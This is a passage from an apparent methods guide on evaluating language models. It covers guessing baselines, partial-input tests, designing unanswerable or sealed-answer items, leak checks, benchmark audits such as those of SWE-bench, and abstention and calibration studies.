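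Examiners have long used an equivalent rule that deducts points for wrong answers. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, gives one point for each right answer and deducts 1/(*k* − 1) for each wrong one, where *k* is the number of options. On 100 four-option questions, 70 right and 30 wrong answers earn 70 − 30/3, or 60 points. *MuseBench* (2026) uses the same correction because its questions have different numbers of options. The deduction falls from one point with two options to a quarter of a point with five.

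Both tests set the floor at one divided by the number of options, as did four of the six benchmarks in one part of *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025). If the answers were distributed as unevenly as in the example of the four towns, a correction using this floor would credit a subject with 0.60 when the safe figure is 0.40.

The formula also assumes that a subject either knows an answer or guesses blindly. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026) checked this assumption by asking questions with 2, 3, 5 and 10 options. A subject that knows 40% of the answers should score 70%, 60%, 52% and 46%. Curves of this shape fitted the scores of all four models well (R² of at least 0.94), although the fit includes the trivial one-option case, where every model scores 100%.

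Partial knowledge violates the assumption. A subject that can rule out two of four options on every question and guesses randomly between the other two will score about 50%. The formula converts this to 0.33, although the subject doesn't know any answer for certain.

### More than one guess

Agents can often try again after a wrong answer, and evaluators often run a model several times. If each guess succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent guesses is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) applies this formula to repeated attempts by language models. With ten equally likely answers and five guesses, the chance is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If the agent remembers its wrong guesses and avoids them, the chance rises to 50%.

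The evaluator can instead require the subject to answer correctly several times, as *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks* (2025) proposes. A subject that guesses independently in each trial among five options has a 0.6% chance of being right in at least six of ten trials. But a subject that repeats the same guess will be right in all ten trials or in none, so its floor stays at 20%.

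Trying many prompts and reporting the best one also raises the floor. In *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, Yauney and Mimno (2024) compare the best prompt with the best of equally many random guessers. If one guesser has probability *F* of getting at most *x* items right, the best of *t* independent guessers has probability *F*ᵗ. On 100 questions with two options each, one guesser gets 58 or more right about 7% of the time, but the best of ten does so about half the time and has an expected score of 57.5%. With 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 guessers for the best one's expected score to reach 57.5%.

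Yauney and Mimno applied this floor to six small models, each with up to 200 prompts per task. The best prompt beat the ordinary floor in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those 255 (22%), it did not beat the best of an equal number of guessers.

### Measuring the floor by removing part of the item

Formulas cover only the guessing strategies the evaluator has thought of. To catch others, the evaluator can run a partial-input baseline, which withholds part of the item, as in the Quechua check for recall.

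Early tests of visual question answering measured how well models could guess without seeing the picture. Brown and colleagues recount that the VQA paper reported scores for models that saw only the question. On the Visual7W dataset, models that saw only the question and the candidate answers were competitive with models that also saw the picture.

The method became well known in 2018 through natural language inference, a task in which a model must decide whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Several groups found that models trained on the hypotheses alone did well, even though the hypothesis alone should not determine the answer. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), such a model clearly beat always guessing the most frequent label on six of ten datasets. This was partly because the people who wrote the sentences had habits,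 such as using particular words when asked for a contradiction.

A removal test should remove each part of the item separately. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark of questions about images, has one version without the image and another without the question, in which the model must choose an answer using only the image and the answer options.

### Recent results without the image or the question

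Many current tests have high floors. When *MMGist* (2026) removed the images, language models still correctly answered 66.7% of the questions in AI2D, which asks about diagrams, and 51.2% in MMMU, which covers college subjects. Brown and colleagues measured a similar 52.3% for GPT-4o on MMMU's multiple-choice questions. In *Watch Before You Answer* (2026), GPT-5 scored 57.1% on MMVU, a test of video understanding, without any visual input.

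*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports the most extreme score. Without the images, Gemma4-31B correctly answered 100% of a set of five-option questions about volume, compared with 20% for random guessing. The options followed a fixed layout that revealed the answers.

The floor can also be low. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), models answered 40–69% of the basic questions with the image and 5–9% without it. On the multiple-choice questions about medical scans in *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), text-only scores fell to the 25% expected from guessing.

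Models can also beat chance on multiple-choice tests without seeing the questions. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options from three popular benchmarks. All 12 scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a test of school science. One ARC question asks what could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only item that did not belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle.

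Other successes took more skill. The models often tried to reconstruct the missing question in their written reasoning. On ARC, the reconstruction matched the original in meaning 83% of the time when the answer was right and 9% of the time when it was wrong. Balepur and colleagues conclude that success without the question is not always a flaw in the test. These successes still count toward the floor, however much skill they took, because a subject that infers the answer without reading the passage has not used the ability a reading test is supposed to measure.

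A high floor also doesn't show that a subject guesses when it has the full item. Srikanth and Rudinger make this point in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022). To find out whether the subject guesses, the evaluator can change the passage so that the right answer changes, as in the items where two workers exchange mills.

### Why one removal test can set the floor too low

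The wording of the prompt affects the measured floor. *MIRAGE* usually withheld the images without comment, but when it told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tried. Many evaluators use this instruction to find guessable questions, so they will miss some. Refusals can also lower the floor. *Watch Before You Answer* found that models that refuse to answer without the video will often answer after a slight change to the prompt. An evaluator should keep the original prompt, count refusals separately, and try a few other wordings before settling on a floor.

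A subject may also learn shortcuts that an untrained model lacks. To measure these, Brown and colleagues train a small language model on the test's text. They divide the questions into five parts, train the model on four parts with their answers but no images, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this until every part has been tested. The scores below are the average probability that the model gives to the right option.

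| Test (images removed) | Before training | After training on the other questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5% | 39.1% |
| CV-Bench | 47.3% | 60.3% |
| MMMU, multiple choice | 34.2% | 33.6% |

Before training, the answers in MMStar and VSI-Bench look equally hard to guess, but VSI-Bench contains patterns that a model can learn. MMMU shows almost no such patterns, so GPT-4o's 52.3% score on it probably comes from general knowledge.

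These patterns matter because a model can learn them without seeing the test. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions made from the same templates as VSI-Bench. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so most of the gain is not evidence of better spatial understanding.

*MIRAGE* trained a small, text-only, 3-billion-parameter model on questions about chest X-rays with the X-rays removed. The model outscored every frontier model tested on a held-out set of questions and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

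### Why a baseline at chance does not prove that an item is sound

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, show that items may not require real understanding even if a model without the passage scores no better than chance, because a shortcut may need both the passage and the rest of the item.

To prove this, they built a dataset in which each premise and each hypothesis contains a code word, and the pair of words determines the label. If the premise contains A, the label is "implies" when the hypothesis contains B, "contradicts" when it contains F, and "neither" when it contains D. Other code words combine in the same way, and each appears equally often with all three labels. A model therefore can't beat chance if it sees only one of the sentences, but it can score 100% if it sees both, without understanding either.

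Feng and colleagues then looked for such shortcuts in SNLI, a widely used inference dataset. A model given only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, closing 15% of the gap to a perfect score. One of the newly solved hypotheses was "The young boy is crying", and the added noun was "camera". People in the training data tend to smile at cameras, so the model predicted a contradiction. A person given the hypothesis and only the word "camera" would see no contradiction.

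Copying the nearest example in the wug items is the same kind of habit. The subject needs the question to identify the example and the context to copy from it, so removing either one would hide the habit. A low floor in a removal test therefore rules out only shortcuts that work without the removed part, and the evaluator still needs items on which copying and computing give different answers.

### When models share their guesses

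*Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption that nobody can know the answer to a question about something invented. It used 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3. Each model invented concepts in 17 subjects, such as physics and law, and wrote four-option questions about them. One question was about which two particles take part in the "Peterson interaction", which does not exist, and the model that wrote it had marked "neutrino and neutron" as correct. All 13 models then answered the questions in new sessions, with the options shuffled.

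The models wrote 8,840 questions about invented concepts, half of them directly. For the other half, they first wrote a paragraph about the concept and then a question based on it. The answering models never saw these paragraphs. Guessing at random would succeed 25% of the time. On average, the models chose the answer marked correct in 54% of the direct questions they answered and in 86% of the questions based on a paragraph. If an evaluator corrected the second figure with a floor of 0.25, the models would score 0.81 for knowledge of invented concepts.

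These rates exclude refusals, which were common for some models. Claude 3 Opus, for example, answered only 44% of the direct questions. But almost every model answered nearly all of the questions based on a paragraph, so refusals cannot explain the 86%.

Zhou and colleagues tested several explanations:

- **Length.** In the questions based on a paragraph, most authors made the right answer the longest option more than half of the time. Choosing the longest option therefore beats chance but falls well short of 86%.
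- **Likely wording.** Choosing the option that a model finds most probable as a piece of text did only about as well as a person.
- **Clues that people can see.** Zhou and colleagues answered 340 of the questions themselves as rationally as they could. They got 35% of the direct questions right and 55% of the others.
- **Order of the options.** Keeping the author's original order raised scores, by up to ten points when a model answered its own direct questions. The main results used shuffled options, so order cannot account for them.
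- **Warming up.** When a model wrote five questions in a row, the later ones were easier for other models to answer. The more a model writes, the more predictable its inventions seem to become.
- **Memorized concepts.** For over 90% of the concepts, a web search found nothing relevant. Most older models, including one with 20 billion parameters, scored at or only slightly above chance.

Four of the models also agreed more than chance would predict when they had to answer without any options. Zhou and colleagues think the main cause is overlap in the models' training data, which leads them to invent things in similar ways, but they did not test this directly. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates may differ for current ones.

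Evaluators should use a random number generator, not a language model, to choose the right answers to invented questions, because the model being tested may tend to favor the same answers as the language model.

### Garbling the context by degrees

Testing a model with the passage intact and again with it removed gives two scores. *Enhancing LLM Evaluations* (Bradley, 2024) tests the conditions in between by replacing each character in the passage, with probability *p*, with a random one. The evaluator repeats the test at several values of *p* and plots the scores. At *p* = 0 the passage is intact, and at *p* = 1 only the question and the options are readable.

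A copied answer disappears quickly. If the passage states a four-digit code once and *p* is 0.3, all four digits survive with a probability of about 0.7⁴, or 24%. A subject can often repair a damaged word from the words around it, but not a random digit. One question may therefore become a guess while another about the same passage is still answerable.

Bradley used 10,000 questions about short passages, each question with one right and two wrong options. At full garbling, the best model in his first experiments still scored about 65%, compared with the 1/3 expected from random guessing. Models already knew some of the facts and could eliminate some of the wrong options. In his example, the options are "3", "5" and "10/2". Only one option can be right, and the last two are equal, so the answer must be "3".

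To lower the floor, Bradley gave two models the questions without the passages and kept only the 1,027 questions that both got wrong. Nine models' scores were hard to tell apart on the intact passages but spread out at *p* = 0.3. At *p* = 0.6, all but one model fell well below 1/3.

The way the questions were selected explains a score below chance. The remaining questions are those on which a model's first guess is wrong, and the same model asked again, or a similar one, will tend to repeat that guess. The two models used for the selection and a close relative of one of them did worst at this level of garbling.

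The same problem affects B-Clean, the method *MIRAGE* proposes for cleaning existing tests. It removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. On a microscopy test with five options, this left 23% of the questions, and GPT-5.1's score with the images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below the 20% expected from guessing. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions, so B-Clean would remove about half of a test even if every question required the image.

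An evaluator who removes guessable questions should therefore compare the result with that of removing the same number at random. Brown and colleagues did this when they cut 54% of VSI-Bench. For the video model they had trained, the difference between scores with and without the video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while random cuts left it at 12.4.

### Making answers hard to guess

Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) collected 100 research-level mathematics questions from 49 mathematicians for *Benchmarks in Leipzig*. Their submission rules required each question to have a "unique, well-defined, unguessable answer". They considered an answer unguessable if, roughly, a reader had no realistic chance of getting it right in several guesses without working out any details.

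Allowing several guesses makes the rule much stricter. In one stage, each of three models attempted every question 20 times, and a question counted as solved if at least one attempt was right.

| Equally likely answers | Chance that one guess is right | Chance that at least one of 20 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 88% |
| 100 | 1% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.2% |

Claude Opus 4.7 solved 44 of the questions in this stage, 19 of them in three or fewer of its 20 attempts. If a question had only ten plausible answers, a guesser would be right about twice in 20 attempts, so one to three successes would be little evidence that the model could solve it. If the answer was a long polynomial, even one success would be hard to attribute to luck.

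The mathematicians found the rule hard to follow, and Stump and colleagues note that several questions had very few possible answers. Whole numbers can be easier to guess than their range suggests, because subjects prefer some of them. In the counting study by Dai and Fan, wrong answers that were off by more than ten tended to be round numbers. An answer of 200 is therefore a worse choice than 217, and drawing the number at random from a wide range is better than choosing it by hand.

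If the test needs answer options, they should all be of the same kind, so that none stands out as an engine would among kitchen items. The evaluator can also withhold the options until the model has finished reasoning. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), which covers 27 models and 15 benchmarks, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to how models performed without options only if the models finished their written reasoning before seeing the options.

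When a question has only a few possible answers, the evaluator can group several questions and require every answer to be right. Five questions with four equally likely answers each have 4⁵, or 1,024, possible combinations, so 20 different guesses at the whole set will include the right one only about 2% of the time. A capable subject will also fail more often. If it gets each answer right 95% of the time, with independent errors, it gets all five right only 77% of the time.

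## Building the absent condition

An answer that is hard to guess still isn't absent if the subject can find, compute or recall it. Evaluators commonly rule this out in five ways, each with its own weakness.

| Method | Example | How the answer can slip back in |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the needed fact | A problem about 12 trays of rolls, without the number of rolls per tray | The remaining text implies the fact, or the subject recalls the original problem |
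| Invent an entity | The painter of a mural in a town that doesn't exist | The name turns out to be real, or models tend to invent the same answer |
| Ask for a private value | The colour of one particular street kiosk | Somebody has put a photograph online |
| Hide a random outcome | A code from a random number generator | A file, log or tool result contains it |
| Ask about the future | The winner of next year's election | A newer model has learned the result, or one candidate is the clear favourite |

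Deletion takes the least work because the evaluator can start from a finished derived item. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) applied it to school word problems (GSM8K), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and the mathematics questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test. They chose problems with some context before the final question, kept each original as the answerable version, and cut everything before the question from a copy. The remaining question may mention people and quantities that were never introduced, so the gap can be easy to notice. It is harder to notice when a single clue is removed from a puzzle.

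*Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on invention for its unanswerable questions. Of its 1,200 short questions, 960 come from public question sets and have answers, and the other 240 have none. Of those 240, 96 are about an invented name, work or record, such as the mural "Northern Survey" in the Alderport civic hall. Another 84 join plausible elements into a relation that no source supports, and 60 openly leave out information needed to answer them.

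*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* groups together questions about nonexistent people, fabricated citations and future events, and treats them all as having no correct answer by definition. That is true of the birthplace of somebody who never lived, but a question about next year's election will have a correct answer once the votes are counted, so an evaluator has to give such items an expiry date.

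The methods also differ in whether a true answer exists anywhere. The random code is in the evaluator's records, but the question of who painted the mural in Alderport has no true answer because nobody painted it. Know2Guess stores no answers for its 240 items and gives credit only for abstaining. A guess therefore earns nothing, even on an item that mentions two unlabelled peaks in a spectrum and asks which is the target line. If guesses could earn credit, that item would be guessable, with a floor of 50%. But items with no true answer can't expose a leak, because there is no answer to leak. To detect leaks, the evaluator needs items with a sealed answer, one recorded before the test and kept out of the subject's reach.

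### Missing facts and random outcomes

Uncertainty is epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge, and aleatoric when it comes from randomness that no available evidence removes. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, illustrate the difference with two unfinished sentences about a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation, so a model that is unsure of it lacks a fact that would settle the question. "Vänern is" can continue in many ways, so a model would be unsure of the next word even after unlimited training.

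The two kinds of question call for different responses. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a dog's owner asks how much prednisone to give when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram. A good subject replies that the answer depends on the dog's weight and asks for it, and can add that the dose is 5 mg times the weight in kilograms. A subject with tools might look the missing fact up. If the question is how a fair die will land, there is nothing to ask for or look up. The best reply is a probability of one in six for each face, since declining to answer would withhold what the subject does know.

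When an evaluator draws a locker code at random and hides it, the subject's uncertainty about the code is aleatoric before the draw, because no code exists yet, and epistemic afterwards. A blind guess is equally unlikely to succeed in both cases, but it makes sense to ask for the code only after the draw. A question about an invented entity, such as a mural that doesn't exist, needs a different reply, such as "I don't know of that mural, and I doubt it exists."

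Kirichenko and colleagues sort their questions into six scenarios, two of which come close to this distinction. Further details would make an "underspecified context" question answerable, but not an "answer unknown" question. A third scenario, "stale", covers events after training. In the other three, the subject should correct a false premise, acknowledge other viewpoints on a subjective question, or ask what the user means when the intention is unclear. A subject could do badly on those three while noticing every missing fact, so an average over all six is a poor measure of how well it recognizes absence.

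### Answers that stay fixed and answers that change

Ahdritz and colleagues tested whether a language model can learn to treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. They trained a small model, with about 100 million parameters, on questions made of zeros and ones. The first digit gave the type of question, the next digits identified the question, and the last digit was the answer. For questions starting with 0, they drew the answer at random once and then kept it, so the model could memorize it. For questions starting with 1, they drew a new answer every time. The prompts also contained other questions with their answers, and occasionally included the target question with an answer the model could copy.

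In the examples that Ahdritz and colleagues show, the trained model at first gave the two answers about equal probability for both types of question. The researchers then put a copy of the question, with an answer, at the start of the prompt. For fixed questions, the model shifted towards the answer in the prompt, whether or not it was correct. For redrawn questions, the probabilities stayed about even. This makes sense because an earlier answer is good evidence about the next one only if the answer is fixed, rather than redrawn at random each time.

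The model had unusual help because the first digit always revealed the type. On ordinary text, Ahdritz and colleagues approximated the types by comparing a small model with a larger one. If the small model was unsure of the next token and the larger one was confident, they counted the uncertainty as epistemic. If both were unsure, they counted it as roughly aleatoric. They then showed the small model its own candidate answers as hints and measured how confident it became.

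For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this measure ranked an epistemic and an aleatoric case in the right order 68–71% of the time, compared with 52–56% for the model's initial uncertainty alone. For a 30-billion-parameter model, it did so 61% of the time. The method failed on the Pythia models, which tended to repeat whatever the context contained. A model can therefore learn to copy selectively, but the evidence that existing models do so is modest.

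An evaluator can use the same design for a ladder. One note says that yesterday's locker code was 4271 and that nobody has changed it since. A second note gives the same code for yesterday but says that the lock generated a new random one overnight. Answering 4271 for today's code is right in the first case and unsupported in the second. A subject that confidently answers 4271 in both cases is copying the old code regardless of whether it still applies.

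### Checking the context and the weights

To check that the remaining text doesn't determine the answer, the evaluator can write two completions of an item that fit every remaining sentence but lead to different answers. In the problem about rolls, 20 rolls per tray give a total of 240 and 30 give 360, so the text doesn't fix the total. It still narrows the possibilities, because every possible total is a multiple of 12. If the evaluator can't find a second completion, the deleted fact probably follows from the remaining text, as Orla Venn's mill followed from those of the other three workers.

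Checking the weights for an answer is harder, so the safest answer is one that didn't exist when training ended. The fact itself has to be new, because a new document can describe an old fact. Ahdritz and colleagues used Wikipedia articles created after LLaMA's training cutoff so that the models could not have memorized them. Those articles include one about a play that opened in London in 1844 and another about a German state election in 1924. This did no harm in their study, but a question about the play would not be a safe absent item, because a model could know the answer from older sources.

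Facts that change cause a different problem. FreshQA contains questions whose answers can go out of date, and Kirichenko and colleagues counted a question as unanswerable if its correct answer had changed since the latest knowledge cutoff among their models. A model may well have the old answer stored and give it confidently. Such a question tests whether the model can detect that its information may be stale, which is a different skill from detecting that it never had any. The evaluator also has to recheck dated questions for every new model, and a model with web search may be able to answer them.

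For invented content, Meng and colleagues had several reviewers assess each of the 240 items for clarity, plausibility and whether a unique answer existed. They also searched public indexes for the distinctive names and relations. Neither check found an answer, though they acknowledge that a private or unindexed source could contain one. Real people may share names used in the questions, such as Nadia Okafor and Theo Mercer, but the invented works and records attached to those names make a match unlikely.

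Random values need the least research. The evaluator draws them after training has ended and keeps them away from any file or tool that the subject can reach. Before the test, the evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash of each value (a fingerprint that anyone can compute from the value) to prove later that nobody changed it. The hash alone could reveal a four-digit code, because a subject that can run programs could hash all 10,000 codes and look for the match. Adding a long secret string to the code before hashing it prevents this.

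### A second solver and a search for leaks

A second solver is another model or a person who attempts the item with the same material. If the second solver gives the sealed answer more often than the floor allows, the answer isn't absent. A failure is much weaker evidence, because the second solver may lack the fact too. Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model as a kind of second solver, and for this reason they called the remaining cases only "aleatoric-like". The second solver should at least be stronger than the subject.

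To search for leaks, the evaluator first looks for the sealed value in the prompt, tool results, file names, logs and records of earlier attempts, in every format it could take. The evaluator then counts how many of the subject's replies match the sealed values of their own items, and repeatedly shuffles the values among the items and recounts. If the subject merely favours certain numbers, its replies will match about as often after shuffling as before, but if it has access to the values, they will match far more often before shuffling.

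### Three tests with unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One of the datasets is SQuAD 2.0, an older reading test now mainly of historical interest. Kirichenko and colleagues gave the questions to 20 models and measured how often each model abstained when it should. Size made almost no difference to this rate among Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

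Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason at length before answering made abstention worse, by 24% on average. They compared two pairs of models: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The first model in each pair is a version of the second with extra training in reasoning, so differences in size or original training data can't explain the result. However, two pairs from early 2025 are weak evidence about reasoning models in general, especially current ones.

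Giving s1.1 more room to reason raised its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention on unanswerable ones stayed level or fell. Its written reasoning often included doubts, yet the model still gave a definite answer, sometimes after making up the missing information. Kirichenko and colleagues got mixed results when they varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1. A prompt that described when not to answer raised abstention for both kinds of model, so part of the failure comes from how models interpret the task.

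The abstention scores may be inaccurate, because a small Llama model judged whether each reply was an abstention. It agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample of replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model. The problems with deleted information also come from public tests, so a model that supplies the "missing" numbers may be recalling them, just as GPT-4o could answer some Linguistics Olympiad questions without the information it needed. Comparing the reply with the answer to the intact problem would help to distinguish recalled numbers from made-up ones, since made-up numbers will seldom lead to the original answer and recalled ones will.

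In *Know2Guess*, 213 of the 1,080 test questions are unanswerable. These are the results for five of the nine models:

| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Abstains on unanswerable questions | Abstains on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 92% | 6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | 44% | 94% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34% | 100% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28% | 81% | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 11% | 0.1% |

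Qwen3-8B would look perfect if judged only on the unanswerable questions, but it also declined more than a third of the answerable ones. Llama 3's 11% is partly due to the prompt. With a shorter prompt that offered the same choices, it abstained on 73% of the unanswerable questions, and its accuracy on the answerable ones fell only from 41% to 37%.

The way an item lacks its answer also seems to affect how often models abstain. Llama 3 abstained on 40% of the questions that openly leave something out, on 4% of those about a single invented entity, and on none of those that join plausible elements into an unsupported relation. Mistral made 11 of its 13 mistakes on unsupported relations. A gap seems to be easier to detect when the question itself reveals it than when detecting it requires stored knowledge.

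Even the high abstention rates may be partly due to the style of the questions. Meng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 120 separate questions, using only words and short letter sequences. Given an unanswerable and an answerable question from the test, it ranked them in the right order about 98% of the time, helped by words such as "observatory", "composer" and "festival". The classifier contains no facts about murals or medals, so a model could get a similar result by recognizing how invented questions tend to be worded. Meng and colleagues treat this as a warning about their own test.

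ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, avoided invented entities. Fifty of their 200 private questions ask about real facts that supposedly nobody could know without having been there. One is about the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026. Each question has four options, and 15 models answered every question three times, each time with a probability that the answer was right. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 28% of the unknowable ones right, or 14 of 50. Somebody guessing at random would do at least that well about 36% of the time.

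The stronger models typically gave a 25% probability of being right, as a guesser should, but were right far more often. ffrench-Constant and colleagues call this underconfidence, but it may equally mean that the answers were not absent. A kiosk seldom changes colour, so an old photograph or description could have reached the training data despite the date in the question. Some options may also have been likelier than others. Either way, the volunteer scored at chance level, so a second solver's failure doesn't prove absence. Outsiders can't investigate further because the questions are private, so it is safest to treat them as guessable items with an unknown floor.

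### What a correct answer to an absent item shows

If a subject gives the sealed answer to an absent item, the cause is luck, a leak or recall. Suppose the evaluator estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that the locker code has leaked, and assumes that a subject with the code would always use it. Without a leak, a guess succeeds 1 time in 10,000. One correct answer then makes a leak about ten times as likely as luck. But if 20 models each guess 500 codes, the chance of at least one lucky hit is 63%, so a single hit in a test that large only justifies a closer look.

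Two reruns help tell the causes apart. In the first, the evaluator keeps the value and removes everything except the question. In the second, the evaluator restores the original setting and draws a new value.

| Cause | Same value, only the question | New value, original setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Right again | Wrong |
| Leak outside the question | Wrong | Right again |
| Luck | Wrong, unless the subject repeats its guess | Almost always wrong |

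If both reruns succeed, the question itself probably reveals the answer, for instance through an item number that encodes it. The model cannot have recalled a value that was drawn after training.

Some benchmarks contain absent items by accident. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The audit found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), or at least 16% of the full set. In 49 of the 82, the tests require a particular implementation and reject other correct ones. In another 26, the tests check for functions that the problem description never mentions.

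When a test depends on information missing from the problem description, failing it doesn't measure a model's programming ability. One problem requires a change to how a program draws diagrams of code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description doesn't mention that name, so a correct repair that calls the function something else fails. In another problem, the tests cover three separate faults in a mathematical function, but the description covers only one. Models often repaired that fault and failed on the other two.

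Successes on such problems are suspicious, and OpenAI began to look for recall after GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Some successes are stronger evidence of recall than others. A programmer might arrive at the name `get_annotation` by following the pattern of `get_visibility`, a function already in the surrounding code, so that item is guessable. GPT-5.2's remark about the Django version that introduced `edit_only` is harder to explain as a guess. The remark shows recall, but it doesn't prove that the model had trained on the test's own solutions, because the detail could have come from Django's public release notes.

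OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that recommendation after a second audit. It estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Its automated pipeline, with a researcher making the final decision, flagged 200 tasks, and human engineers flagged 249. The flaws include overly strict tests, unstated requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests so lenient that incomplete fixes pass.

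By then the pass rate of leading models on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The pipeline identified lenient tests as the most common complaint for 4.1% of the tasks, and the engineers did so for 9.4%. Another 23% to 25% of the tasks had flaws that should make a correct solution fail. If every such task were impossible, no model could score above about 77%. Models must therefore have passed some tasks whose requirements the reviewers thought nobody could infer.

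Perhaps those requirements were easier to guess than the reviewers believed, or perhaps the models recalled them. In its first audit, OpenAI found fewer and weaker signs of recall on SWE-bench Pro than on the Verified set, which makes guessing somewhat more likely but doesn't exclude recall. An evaluator could add the unstated requirement to the description, which moves that detail from the absent condition to the copied one. If a model passes equally often with and without the addition, it already had the detail or could guess it.

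## Matching the conditions so that wording does not give them away

If unanswerable questions look different from answerable ones, a subject can tell them apart without judging whether the answer can be known. The clue may be a single word, the tense, the length of the prompt or the topic. Meng and colleagues ran a classifier on Know2Guess that told the two kinds of question apart from their wording alone.

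People who write unanswerable questions tend to leave such clues by accident. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020) found that in SQuAD 2.0, 85% of the questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" are unanswerable. The question writers seem to have used negation more often when they needed a question without an answer.

Wording can reveal whether a question is answerable even when people asked it because they wanted the answer. In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020), models that saw only the question predicted answerability with over 70% accuracy on two collections of such questions, compared with 63% on SQuAD 2.0. Some of the questions contained phrases such as "which of the following", which refer to a missing list. A revealing word adds little to overall accuracy if few questions contain it, so an evaluator should check individual words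 as well as overall accuracy.

### Forecasts beside a panel of data

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, preprint, August 2026) shows how matched questions help and how one word can undermine them. Aggarwal gave 12 frontier models the role of an analyst's assistant. In the first experiment, a client asks whether a share will close higher in ten trading days. The model can give a probability, search the web for information up to the present day, or decline because nobody can reliably know. Aggarwal counts any probability as a commitment and treats declining as correct.

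Short-term price movements are close to a coin flip, and all the dates fall after the models' training ended. The questions are therefore guessable, with a chance accuracy of 50%, and the experiment measures whether the model commits to an answer.

| What the model sees besides the question | Share of replies that commit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.5% |
| The current price and an earlier one | 14.8% |
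| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

The question stays the same in all four versions, so its wording cannot explain the rise from 6.5% to 54.0%. But the panel might contain useful information, so Aggarwal ran a second experiment on 24 combinations of asset and date. Models committed in 24.5% of cases with a thin panel, 37.6% with a full, real one and 36.8% with a full panel on which every number was false. The false numbers came from the same asset on another date and were adjusted to be consistent with one another. Aggarwal sometimes calls the thin version "no panel", but it still shows the price, its change over seven days and two indicators. The comparison therefore shows that extra indicators make models commit more often, and that false ones have about the same effect as true ones.

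Individual models varied widely around these averages. The three Claude models committed in 1.4% of cases with the thin panel and 40.3% with either full panel. Four other models never committed in this experiment, and three committed almost every time, whatever the panel showed.

"Commitment" also includes probabilities close to 50%. If Aggarwal counts only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50%, the 54.0% in the first experiment falls to 7.5%. So most of the models that committed asserted little beyond the evidence, but their probabilities still scored slightly worse than a constant 50% would have.

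The models could recognize the problem when asked about it. Instructing them to decide first whether the question was knowable cut commitment from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an instruction of the same length to be thorough and diligent cut it only to 47.6%.

### The matched answerable questions

A low commitment rate could mean that a model declines everything. Aggarwal therefore built three more question sets, the transfer sets, about cryptocurrency prices, sports fixtures and the weather. Each has 24 unanswerable questions and 24 answerable ones about the same kind of panel, such as whether an indicator is above 42.6. The 12 models declined none of the answerable questions and made one error in 859 answers. Trouble reading the panels therefore doesn't explain why many of them also committed to forecasts on the unanswerable questions.

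These questions make it possible to calculate Youden's J, a measure that comes from medical testing. It is the share of unanswerable questions that the subject declines minus the share of answerable questions that it declines, here in percentage points:

*J* = P(decline | unanswerable) − P(decline | answerable)

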